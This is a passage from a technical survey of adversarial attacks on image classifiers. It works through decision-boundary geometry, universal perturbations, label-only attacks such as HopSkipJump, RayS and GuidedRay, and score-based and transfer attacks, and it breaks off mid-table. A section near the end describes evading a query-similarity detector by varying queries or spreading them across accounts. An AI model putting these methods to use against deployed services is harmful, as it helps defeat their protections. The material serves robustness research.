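A lower bound requires a proof that no misclassified image exists within some distance. In the bent example, the gradient of B's logit is at most 8.1 long anywhere within 0.2 of x. The logit must rise by 1 to change the label, so no perturbation shorter than 1/8.1, or about 0.123, can reach B. C is much further away. The distance therefore lies between 0.123, from the proof, and 0.177, from DeepFool's shortened perturbation. The true value is 0.170.

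Formal verification does the same for networks, with far more complex calculations. Exact methods exist for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. These networks are piecewise linear, so a solver can in principle search every piece. Croce and Hein note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and that exact methods do not scale to the large networks in common use. For those networks, most published distances are only upper bounds.

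The flat-boundary formula can overestimate or underestimate the distance, so by itself it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. It gives 0.2 for the bent example, which is too large, and would still give 0.2 if the boundary bent the other way, when the true distance would be greater. Searching along the formula's direction for the point where the label changes gives an upper bound. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) finds that this bound is often close to the shortest distance found by a fuller search.

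### Total change against concentrated change

Under L1, the formula puts the whole change into the pixel with the largest weight, which fits the salt-and-pepper look of L1 perturbations. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether that concentration is necessary by keeping the L1 budget and capping the change to any single value.

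In the original two-pixel example, the L1 distance to B is 0.25, all of it in the second pixel. If each pixel can change by at most 0.15, the attacker brightens the second pixel by 0.15 and the first by 0.133, for a total of 0.283, which is 13% more than without the cap. If the cap is below 1/7, the L-infinity distance, the attacker can't reach B even by changing both pixels as much as the cap allows.

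For ImageNet, Shirian and colleagues set the L1 budget at 20, enough to turn 20 colour values from black to full brightness. Capping the change to each value at 4/255 forces an attacker who uses the whole budget to spread it over at least 1,275 of the 150,528 values, but this lowered the success rate of APGD's L1 version against ResNet-50 only from 89% to 85%. For each of 18 combinations of attack, ordinary network and dataset, they found the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the original success rate. It was always between 2/255 and 32/255. At these caps, the largest change to any value was typically 80% smaller than without one, and the effective number of altered values nearly tripled. The attacks probably still succeed because many pixel values have similar gradients, so spreading the change over them makes it only slightly less effective.

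The attack must apply any cap on perturbation size during its search. When Shirian and colleagues ran FMN without a cap on a CIFAR-10 network and then clipped the finished perturbations to 16/255, only 4% still worked. When they applied the cap at every step, 92% worked.

Their results for vision transformers also show how loose an upper bound can be. Against ViT-B/16, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images with no cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation that respects the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed many that would have succeeded. By contrast, every cap they tried against XCiT, a transformer trained against L-infinity perturbations, reduced APGD's successes by more than 5%. Against the ImageNet version of XCiT, another attack, SLIDE, lost none of its successes with a cap of 4/255, but it fooled the network on only 6% of images, compared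 with APGD's 21%. How much an L1 attack depends on concentrated changes therefore varies with both the network and the search.

### The shape of the boundary near an image

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) used minimum-norm attacks to find the nearest boundary point for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured how the boundary curves there. Curvature in a given direction is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary in that direction. It is positive if the boundary curves around the image and negative if it curves away. On two small convolutional networks, the boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few, with a bias towards negative curvature.

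The curved directions were largely the same from one image to the next. Fawzi and colleagues computed them from 100 training images and found that the boundary near unseen images was also strongly curved along them. They then kept the leading 200 of these shared directions, out of 3,072 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a perturbation's length lies within them:

| Change to the image | First network (LeNet) | Second network (NiN) |
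|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The figure for noise matches chance, since the square root of 200/3,072 is 0.255. The shortest adversarial perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, so its high figure means the perpendiculars at different images share many of the same directions. Noise restricted to these directions also changed far more labels than noise that avoided them.

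The low figure for the difference between two images fits another of their findings, that on ImageNet about 80% of random points on the straight line between two images with the same label also had that label. When the line left the region, they could always find a bent path that stayed inside, even if one end was an adversarial example. So an altered picture that the network calls a puma lies in the same connected region as pictures of real pumas. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) reports evidence that a closed loop within a region can be filled with a surface that also stays inside.

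Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, asked how many separate directions lead to a nearby boundary. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found the shortest adversarial perturbation, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, with most of the growth in the first few directions. On the ordinary network, even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to see. The boundary was usually close in random directions between these 50 as well, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie behind narrow spikes in the boundary. However, they left out directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range, up to 60% of the sample for the ordinary network. The boundary is probably distant in those directions, so the average distance may be too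 low.

Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter, and it had a larger effect than the choice of architecture. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found a similar effect when they divided the curvature of the network's output by its slope. This ratio averaged 74 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 1.7 for one trained on SuperDeepFool's examples. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training also made the wrong labels around an image more varied for eight of the ten classes, and they suggest that these labels reflect similarity of meaning less closely. An attacker who excludes only the true label may therefore get a less predictable wrong label on such a network.

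Both groups measured curvature on convolutional networks with small images, so their findings may not carry over to vision transformers. Labib and colleagues list a vision transformer among the models that best resisted their version of DeepFool, but this may be either because the attack was weak or because the decision boundary was far away.

### One perturbation for most images

If the perpendiculars at different images point in similar directions, one perturbation might push many images across their boundaries. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues used DeepFool to build such perturbations in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). Their algorithm starts with a blank perturbation v and adds it to each training image in turn. If an image keeps its label, DeepFool computes the smallest further change that alters the label. The algorithm adds this change to v, then shrinks v if it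 exceeds the size limit. It repeats the pass through the images until v changes enough of their labels.

The patterns were computed from 10,000 training images with an L-infinity budget of 10/255 and tested on 50,000 other ImageNet photographs. The fooling rate is the share of photographs whose label changes.

| Network used to compute the pattern | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five networks |
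|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42% to 72% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 40% to 74% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 46% to 51% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39% to 46% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 56% to 73% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 54% to 74% |

A pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new photographs. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) computed a pattern from only 16 images, using singular vectors (the directions that a linear map stretches most), and reached a fooling rate of 56% on one network.

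A perturbation that fools a classifier on most images has to be larger than one made for a single image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the L2 norm of theirs to about 4% of a typical image's norm, roughly 20 times the average for DeepFool's perturbations on GoogLeNet.

Similar perpendiculars explain only part of this success. If the boundary near an image is flat, a pattern crosses it only if the pattern points towards it. A pattern that points away from the boundary, or runs parallel to it, has no effect however strong it is. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) shows that positive curvature removes this limitation. Suppose an image lies at distance d inside a boundary that curls around it with radius R. An attacker who moves it sideways, parallel to the nearest piece of boundary, crosses after a distance of

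$$\sqrt{2Rd - d^2}.$$

With d = 1 and R = 10, this is about 4.4, and moving in the opposite direction works equally well. The paper proves that universal perturbations exist if the boundaries near many images curve positively along most directions of a common subspace. The bias towards negative curvature is compatible with this proof, which requires only some shared directions with positive curvature. Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they measured.

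The proof assumes that directions of curvature are shared across boundary points, but geometry alone gives no reason to expect this. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that these directions are specific to one boundary point and could be entirely different at another. Fawzi and colleagues' measurements support the assumption for two small networks. The wrong labels suggest a further reason why one pattern works on many images. On GoogLeNet, the pattern sent most photographs to a few dominant labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect occupy large regions of the input space. A pattern can push many different images towards the same large region without relying on curvature.

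Training against these patterns helped only a little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on images that contained ten different universal perturbations, then computed a new one for the retrained network. The new perturbation still fooled the network on 76.2% of photographs, compared with 93.7% before the extra training.

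## Finding the boundary from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can't compute the gradients that DeepFool, FAB and FMN rely on. Small changes to the two-pixel image x = (0.5, 0.5) all return the label A, so the attacker learns nothing from them. The attacker can instead start at a distant image that already has a wrong label and work back towards x.

Suppose the attacker has found (0.9, 0.5), which the classifier labels B. The label must change somewhere on the straight line from there to x, and the attacker can find where by binary search. The attacker queries the midpoint, (0.7, 0.5), gets A, and keeps the half between 0.7 and 0.9. The next three queries, with the first pixel at 0.8, 0.85 and 0.825, return A, B and A. Each query halves the interval, so ten of them locate the crossing to within 0.0004. The crossing is at x₁ = 0.833, which is 0.333 from x.

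The nearest boundary point, (0.62, 0.66), is only 0.2 away. Some attacks slide along the boundary towards it. Others treat the distance to the boundary as a function of direction and search for the direction that minimizes it.

### A random walk along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, the first attack of this kind to work on deep networks and ImageNet photographs. It repeats four steps:

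1. Draw a random change whose length is a small fraction of the current distance to the original image.
2. Adjust the change so that it moves the image sideways, keeping the distance to the original constant.
3. Add a small step towards the original.
4. Query the model. Keep the new image if its label still meets the attacker's goal, and otherwise discard it and draw again.

From (0.833, 0.5), a sideways move upwards stays in B's region and one downwards lands in A's. In general, about half of the sideways moves should succeed if they are short enough for the boundary to look flat. The attack therefore also checks the label after each sideways move, to track how often these moves succeed. It shortens them when far fewer than half succeed and lengthens them otherwise. It adjusts the step towards the original in a similar way, and stops when that step has shrunk almost to zero.

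The goal affects only the starting image and the test in step 4. To exclude the true label, the attack starts from random noise that the model labels as something else. To force a chosen label, it starts from any image that the model already gives that label.

On three ImageNet networks, the Boundary Attack's median L2 perturbations were 12% to 24% larger than DeepFool's but smaller than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack at its default settings. That is impressive for an attack that uses only predicted labels, although DeepFool's perturbations are often far from minimal.

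Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, call the number of queries the main obstacle to using the Boundary Attack in practice. Online services charge for queries and limit their rate (Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time). The attack also discards every failed move, even though a failure shows which side of the boundary the move led to.

### Estimating the direction of the boundary

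HopSkipJump, the attack that Chen and colleagues propose, uses the failures as well. At a boundary point x_t, it tries N random directions u_i of length 1, moves a small distance δ along each, and averages them:

$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(x_t + \delta u_i)\, u_i,$$

where φ is 1 if the label meets the goal and −1 if it doesn't. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an average over random samples, of the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

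From (0.833, 0.5), steps right and up return B, so those directions count as they are. Steps left and down return A, so the minus sign reverses them to right and up. The average of the four is (0.5, 0.5), which is 8 degrees from the true perpendicular, (0.6, 0.8). Averaging over many random directions would bring the estimate closer.

The estimate works only near the boundary. At (0.9, 0.5), the boundary is 0.04 away, so every query within a smaller radius returns B. All the directions then count as positive, and the estimate is an average of random vectors, with no information about the boundary. A larger radius reaches the other side, but the boundary may bend within it. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a point exactly on the boundary, the expected estimate approaches the true perpendicular as δ shrinks. Their bound on the error grows with the square of the product of δ and the number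 of pixel values, so larger images need a smaller δ.

*PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers whose answers are partly random, gives the original attack's usual radius as the current distance divided by the number of pixel values. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph at a distance of 10, this changes a typical pixel value by less than two ten-millionths. Saving the result as an ordinary image file would round this away. The standard settings therefore assume that the model accepts unrounded numbers, and an attacker who can only upload image files would need a much larger radius.

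Once it has v, HopSkipJump steps along it into the region with the desired label. It halves the step if the label is wrong, then runs a binary search back towards the original image x. With the exact perpendicular and a step of 0.1, the two-pixel image goes from (0.833, 0.5) to (0.893, 0.58). The search then meets the boundary at (0.762, 0.553), which reduces the distance from x from 0.333 to 0.268. After five rounds, the distance is 0.203. For an L-infinity limit, the attack steps along the signs of v and replaces the straight-line search with clipping.

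Chen and colleagues also prove that the iteration converges if the gradient is exact and there are two classes, but only to a point where the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. The two-pixel image has two such points, (0.62, 0.66) on the boundary with B and (0.1, 0.5) on the boundary with C. An attacker who wants to exclude A and starts in C's strip ends at (0.1, 0.5), as FMN did. Trying several starting images reduces this risk but uses more queries.

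*Back in Black* (2021) compares attacks that work without access to the model's weights. It reports that HopSkipJump achieves smaller median perturbations and higher success rates than both the Boundary Attack and OPT, an attack that searches over directions.

### Searching over directions

Let g(θ) be the distance from x to the first point in the direction θ whose label meets the goal:

$$g(\theta) = \min \left\{ \lambda > 0 : \text{the label of } x + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|} \text{ meets the goal} \right\}.$$

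For the two-pixel image with A excluded, g is 0.333 to the right, 0.25 upwards and 0.2 along (0.6, 0.8). It is 0.4 to the left, where C begins, and infinite downwards, because the label stays A all the way to the edge. The label changes abruptly, but g changes smoothly over most directions, so a standard optimiser can minimise it.

OPT estimates the gradient of g by comparing g(θ) with its value in slightly different directions. Each value requires a full binary search, so this takes many queries. Its successor, Sign-OPT, checks only whether the boundary is closer in the new direction, which takes a single query at the old distance. If the label there meets the goal, the boundary is closer, and otherwise it is further away. In the two-pixel case, tilting the direction from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) and testing at a distance of 0.333 returns B, so the boundary is closer in the tilted direction. (A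 binary search would have given the new distance as 0.296.) Sign-OPT adds up the random directions, each multiplied by the sign of the change in distance. HopSkipJump does much the same, but Sign-OPT's test points are all equally far from x.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, calculate how good such an estimate can be. Let γ be the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient of g. With q random directions at right angles to one another and d pixel values, the average of its square is

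$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2] = \frac{1}{d}\left( \frac{2}{\pi}(q-1) + 1 \right).$$

With 200 directions, the typical cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.20 for a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.03 for a 224 × 224 photograph. The photograph's estimate is 88 degrees from the true gradient, barely better than a random guess. Reducing the angle to 60 degrees would take about 59,000 queries per step. This is why label-only attacks on photographs need thousands of queries, and why most later improvements either reduce the dimension d or replace random directions with better ones.

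For attacks under an L-infinity limit, RayS searches only directions made of +1s and −1s, because the best perturbations under that limit often change every pixel value by the full budget, as FGSM does. It starts with +1 everywhere, then flips the signs in each half of the image, each quarter, each eighth and so on, keeping a flip whenever it brings the boundary closer. On the two-pixel image, the starting direction already reaches B at 0.143, which is the minimum.

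*ADBA* (2024) keeps this scheme but, instead of measuring the boundary distance for every flip, compares two candidate directions at the same distance. If only one of them produces a wrong label, the boundary is closer in that direction. A variant picks the test distance from the median of typical boundary distances, because a test near the median is most likely to separate the two candidates.

### Shortcuts from geometry

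*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the Curvature-aware Geometric Black-box Attack (CGBA), which searches along a semicircle instead of a straight line. The attack estimates the perpendicular to the boundary as HopSkipJump does, then draws a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary point, curving towards the side the perpendicular points to. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the current boundary point is. The attack finds a point on the semicircle with the original label, then repeatedly halves the angle between that point and the current boundary point until it locates where the semicircle crosses the boundary.

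If the boundary is flat and the perpendicular is exact, one such search finds the nearest boundary point. The lines from that point to the original and to the current boundary point meet at a right angle, so by Thales' theorem it lies on the circle. In the two-pixel case, the circle has centre (0.667, 0.5) and radius 0.167, and it crosses the boundary again at the nearest point, (0.62, 0.66), which HopSkipJump only approached over several rounds.

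The region with a chosen label may be narrow and its boundary strongly curved. A variant, CGBA-H, therefore starts at a wider angle and halves it until it finds a point with the chosen label, then searches in a straight line back towards the original image.

The Triangle Attack forms a triangle from the original image x, the current adversarial image P and a candidate Q, without estimating the perpendicular to the boundary. By the law of sines, Q is closer to x than P is whenever the angle at P is smaller than the angle at Q. So the attacker can pick the angles first, then use one query to check whether the classifier mislabels Q. With P at (0.833, 0.5), an angle of 30 degrees at x and 40 degrees at P puts Q at about (0.697, 0.614). The classifier gives Q the wrong label, B, so this one query reduces the distance to x from 0.333 to 0.228.

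The Triangle Attack also uses only patterns that vary slowly across the picture, which reduces the effective number of dimensions, d. Restricting the search to 3 × 56 × 56 values, for example, reduces d from 150,528 to 9,408 and makes the typical cosine from 200 queries four times as large. The gain is smaller if much of the true gradient lies outside the restricted space.

### Substitute models and momentum

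A substitute model can supply better directions than random ones. Ma and colleagues' attack, Prior-OPT, follows the current direction to the substitute's boundary and computes there which change in direction would bring that boundary closer. It then tests this change on the real model and weights each direction by its measured effect, so a misleading substitute does little harm. Even a direction with a cosine of 0.1 is useful, because the squared cosine is about twelve times the average that 200 random directions achieve on a 224 × 224 photograph.

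How much a substitute helps depends heavily on its design. Against the convolutional network ResNet-101, adding a related substitute, ResNet-50, reduced the mean L2 distance after 10,000 queries from 4.75 to 2.16. Against Swin, a vision transformer, the same substitute reduced it only from 9.90 to 9.63. Adding ConViT, also a transformer, reduced it to 4.90.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, speed up the search with momentum. Their attack, ARS-OPT, uses a running record of earlier updates to predict where the search direction is heading, and estimates the gradient there. PARS-OPT adds substitute models, and ARS-OPT-S restricts the random directions to 3 × 56 × 56 values. The table gives mean L2 distances for 1,000 ImageNet photographs on the Inception-v4 network. Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT each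 use two substitutes.

| Attack | Excluded class, 2,000 queries | Excluded class, 10,000 | Chosen class, 2,000 | Chosen class, 10,000 | Chosen class, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 79.0 | 33.0 | 19.5 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 8.8 | 65.2 | 27.5 | 16.3 |
| CGBA-H | 15.1 | 4.1 | 56.3 | 20.0 | 11.6 |
| Prior-OPT | 13.4 | 3.1 | 42.6 | 21.4 | 18.0 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 65.5 | 24.0 | 12.7 |
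| PARS-OPT | 9.9 | 3.1 | 43.9 | 17.2 | 12.3 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.0 | 3.9 | 59.2 | 15.4 | 7.4 |

These images have 268,203 values, so a distance of 3.1 changes a typical value by one and a half storage steps, and a distance of 33 changes it by sixteen. Substitutes help most when the attacker only wants to exclude the true label or has few queries. For a chosen label and 20,000 queries, ARS-OPT-S, which uses no substitute, does best. Ma and colleagues note that a direction that leads to the chosen class in the real model may lead to another class in the substitute, so the attack has to aim at a different label there.

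Momentum alone made little difference to excluded-class attacks on Inception-v4, where ARS-OPT ended with slightly worse results than Sign-OPT, but it helped more with chosen labels. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method converges faster than Sign-OPT if g is convex. This assumption fails even for the two-pixel image, where g has one minimum towards B and another towards C.

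They also attacked a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text descriptions, trying to rule out the true label. An attack succeeded if it did this while changing a typical value by less than about eight storage steps. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images, ARS-OPT on 30.7%, Prior-OPT with two substitutes on 73.4% and PARS-OPT with two on 78.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the substitutes.

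### Attacks with very few queries

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the starting direction. Its attack, DPAttack, analyses the photograph in small blocks and generates noise that is strongest at the spatial frequencies where the photograph varies most. Networks also tend to be sensitive to changes at those frequencies, and computing the noise takes no queries. The signs of this noise form patches of neighbouring pixels that all brighten or all darken. DPAttack then refines the direction by flipping whole groups of patches, whereas RayS flips equal-sized blocks that may cut through patches.

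Liu and colleagues tested excluded-class attacks on ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet photographs and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 13 storage steps:

| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | *ADBA* | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 49.5% | 66% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

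A version with a fixed block size succeeded on 37% of the photographs within ten queries, so suitable noise within this budget often changes the label with almost no search. The advantage over *ADBA* is large at 50 queries and disappears by 5,000. HopSkipJump hardly improves after 500 queries under this limit, but its L2 perturbations keep shrinking for thousands of queries in Xu and colleagues' tests. A ranking of label-only attacks therefore holds only for the norm used.

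DPAttack's lead also shrinks against networks trained on adversarial examples. With 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 48.5% of 200 ImageNet photographs, compared with 45% for *ADBA* and 44.5% for RayS, so it beat *ADBA* by seven images. On Google's image-labelling service, at the budget of 0.05, DPAttack changed the top label of every test photograph with an average of 19 queries, while *ADBA* changed it for 53% of them.

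### Searching in a compressed space

Khine and colleagues reduce the number of dimensions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter code and reconstructs the image from it. Their attack, Latent Geometric Chords (LGC), runs CGBA's semicircle search on these codes. Reconstruction loses fine detail, so the attack submits the original image with a perturbation added. The perturbation is the difference between the images reconstructed from the original and altered codes.

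The tests of LGC used 200 ImageNet photographs per network for excluding the true label and 200 pairs per network for forcing a chosen label. With a chosen label on ResNet-50, the mean L2 distance from the original after 10,000 queries was 12.8 for LGC, 21.6 for HopSkipJump and 50.4 for CGBA-H. LGC's altered pictures also looked more like the originals, scoring 0.96 on a standard index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.73 for HopSkipJump. For excluding the true label on a vision transformer, however, ordinary CGBA achieved a smaller distance than LGC, 1.7 compared with 3.1.

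The chosen-class results are less convincing for two reasons. First, CGBA-H clearly beats HopSkipJump in Xu and colleagues' comparison but does far worse than HopSkipJump on Khine and colleagues' convolutional networks, so Khine and colleagues may have used poor settings for CGBA-H. Second, LGC must start from a code that produces the chosen label. When the first attempt fails, Khine and colleagues adjust the code by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, but they don't say which model supplies the gradient. If it is the model under attack, those runs used more than labels.

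### Why choosing the label costs more queries

A chosen-class attack often needs a larger perturbation than an excluded-class attack, and with label-only access the attacker also has to find a starting point. In the two-pixel case, a random image has a 36% chance of getting a label other than A, but only a 10% chance of getting C. With 1,000 classes, random noise will almost never produce the label the attacker wants, so most attacks start from a photograph of that class. Moving from there back toward the original image takes many queries. On Inception-v4, HopSkipJump's chosen-class perturbations were larger after 20,000 queries (19.5) than its excluded-class perturbations after 6,000 (17.9).

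That comparison probably understates the gap. Ma's and Xu's groups both used the next label in the dataset's numbering as the target, and ImageNet often numbers related classes consecutively. For example, the target for a photograph of a malamute is the Siberian husky. Random targets would probably need larger changes to the image.

For attacks like RayS, which use only directions of +1s and −1s, even a photograph of the chosen class may not be enough. Keeping only the signs of the difference between two images gives a direction that may miss the class altogether. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, tried 5,000 such directions on an ImageNet network and scanned along each. When the second image belonged to the chosen class, 10.1% of the directions reached that class, compared with 0.5% when it came from another class. (They also report that a single query, at one distance along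 the direction, confirms 47% of such directions, which is hard to reconcile with 10.1% for a scan of the whole line.)

The GuidedRay attack creates many varied directions from one or more photographs of the chosen class by rotating them, cropping them, changing their colours or adding noise. It tests each direction with one query until the classifier returns the chosen label, then refines that direction as RayS does. For the excluded-class goal, it starts from noisy copies of the original image instead. The table gives success rates after 5,000 queries, with one reference photograph for each chosen-class attempt.

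| Dataset | Goal | L-infinity budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | GuidedRay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | exclude the true label | 0.01 | 39.7% | 54.1% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | force a random label | 0.03 | 51.8% | 38.9% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | exclude the true label | 0.01 | 52.0% | 74.3% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | force a random label | 0.03 | 16.6% | 3.0% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet | exclude the true label | 0.03 | 19.2% | 93.4% | 93.9% |
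| ImageNet | force a random label | 0.2 | 35.5% | 0% | 40.2% |

On ImageNet, GuidedRay forced a chosen label in 40.2% of cases, less than half its success rate without a chosen label, even though the budget for forcing one was almost seven times as large. That budget, 0.2, is 51 storage steps, so the result does not show that an attacker can force a label invisibly with 5,000 queries. GuidedRay clearly improves the start of the search. With 30 reference photographs instead of one, its success rate on ImageNet rose to 77.4%.

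GuidedRay forced the chosen label on 5.7% of images when tested against two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist perturbations, with a perturbation budget of 0.03. No other attack in that test exceeded 1.3%.

### Watching for suspicious queries

Label-only attacks send many nearly identical pictures. HopSkipJump, for example, tests a cluster of pictures that differ from each other far less than any two ordinary photographs do. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that a service could treat a burst of similar queries as fraud. Blacklight, a defence of this kind, computes a compact fingerprint of each incoming picture and raises an alarm when too many recent fingerprints match.

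Liu and colleagues tested the detector with a limit of 100 queries per image. It detected six existing attacks in 95% to 100% of runs, usually within about a dozen queries, and the standard version of DPAttack in 76.5% of runs. When they varied the queries so that the fingerprints no longer matched, it detected none of the runs, and the attack succeeded on 43% of images.

This result shows a weakness in one similarity measure, and a monitor that compared pictures differently might still have noticed the attack. A looser comparison would raise more false alarms, since ordinary users also submit similar pictures, such as several shots of the same scene. An attacker could also spread the queries over several accounts, or prepare the perturbation on a substitute model and send only a few queries. Attacks that need 20 queries give a monitor few queries to compare. Monitoring is probably more useful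 against chosen-class attacks, which still need thousands of queries in most of these tests.

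## Attacks through confidence scores and substitute models

An attacker who can see the model's confidence scores can estimate a gradient from how the scores change after small changes to the image. An attacker who can't query the model has to compute gradients on a substitute model.

### Measuring a gradient one value at a time

Softmax hides the logits, but the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is exactly the difference between their logits. An attacker who sees every probability can therefore compute

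$$f(x) = \ln p_t - \ln p_y = z_t - z_y$$

for the true label y and any wrong label t. To find how fast f rises with one pixel value, the attacker raises that value by a small amount h, queries the model, lowers it by h and queries again:

$$g_i \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This is a finite-difference estimate. To see why it works, write f(x ± heᵢ) as f(x) ± hgᵢ plus a curvature term in h² that is the same on both sides. The subtraction cancels f(x) and the curvature term and leaves 2hgᵢ, apart from an error that is much smaller when h is small.

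For the two-pixel image and class B, with h = 0.01, raising and lowering the first pixel by h gives −0.97 and −1.03, a slope of 3. Doing the same to the second pixel gives −0.96 and −1.04, a slope of 4. These four queries recover the vector (3, 4), which is all DeepFool needs.

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so estimating one gradient at two queries per value takes 301,056 queries, and ten steps of PGD take about three million. At 1,800 requests a minute, the limit Chen and colleagues quoted for Google's vision service, a single gradient would take nearly three hours. Rounding can also hide the change the attacker is trying to measure. An attacker who uploads ordinary image files can't make h smaller than one storage step, and raising the second pixel by one step moves B's probability only from 0.180 to 0.183. A service that rounds to two decimals would return 0.18 both times.

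### Random directions and random squares

NES, an attack from 2018 named after "natural evolution strategies", changes all the pixels at once. It draws n random directions uᵢ, each a list of independent normal random numbers, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[f(x + \sigma u_i) - f(x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i,$$

where σ sets the size of the test step. Each difference is about 2σ times g · uᵢ, so each direction counts in proportion to how well it agrees with the true gradient g, and the average over many draws is g itself. In the two-pixel case, the direction (1, 1) contributes (7, 7) and the direction (1, −1) contributes (−1, 1). Their average is (3, 4).

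NES saves queries by using far fewer directions than there are pixel values. With 100 directions, a step takes 200 queries instead of 301,056. Using so few directions makes the gradient estimate poor. For a 224 × 224 photograph, the cosine of its angle with the true gradient is typically about 0.026, and taking signs lowers that to about 0.02. The estimate can still be good enough because an L-infinity budget allows a very long step. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 12.2, and at a cosine of 0.02, about 0.24 of that lies along the true gradient. In Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' tests, the median distance to the boundary for an ordinary ResNet-50 was only 0.09. Real boundaries bend, so NES takes many such steps and makes a new estimate for each.

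Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. Its L-infinity version starts by adding random vertical stripes at the full budget, +ε or −ε. It then picks a random square in the image, sets the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε for each colour channel, and keeps the change if the margin falls. Each attempt takes one query. The squares start large and shrink as the search goes on.

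With a budget of 0.2, the attack on the two-pixel image starts at one of four corners, chosen at random. The corner (0.7, 0.7) is already labelled B. From (0.7, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.7), brightening the darker pixel reaches B. From (0.3, 0.3), changing either pixel alone doesn't lower the margin, because C is the leading rival there, but a square that covers both pixels reaches B in one move. This is one advantage of starting with large squares.

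In *SoK*, a systematic review of 164 attacks on classifiers whose weights are hidden, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) report a test in which Square Attack succeeded on every image with an average of 2,317 queries. That is less than a hundredth of the queries needed to estimate one finite-difference gradient for a 224 × 224 photograph. They also report that with 10,000 queries, attacks that see all the scores succeed almost every time, while the best label-only attack they cite succeeds about 20% of the time.

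### Why a perturbation made on one model fools another

Suppose the attacker of the two-pixel image has a substitute model whose logit for B is 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 4.5, while the real classifier's is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4.5. The shortest change that reaches B on the substitute is (0.16, 0.12). On the real classifier, this change raises B's logit only to −0.04, so the label is still A. Making the change 5% longer is enough to switch the label to B.

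Transfer therefore needs the models' gradients to point in roughly similar directions and the perturbation to go well past the substitute's boundary. Similar gradients are likely because networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar features. The need to go well past the boundary explains why Carlini and Wagner's perturbations transferred better with a larger κ, and why most transfer attacks use the whole perturbation budget.

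A perturbation can also fit the substitute too closely. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 images and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Most tests used ResNet-50 as the substitute. The attacks that exclude the true label took ten steps, except FGSM, which takes one. The paper's averages include ResNet-50 and five defended models, so the last column here averages only the seven other undefended networks.

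| Attack | What it does | Success on ResNet-50 | Average on seven other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
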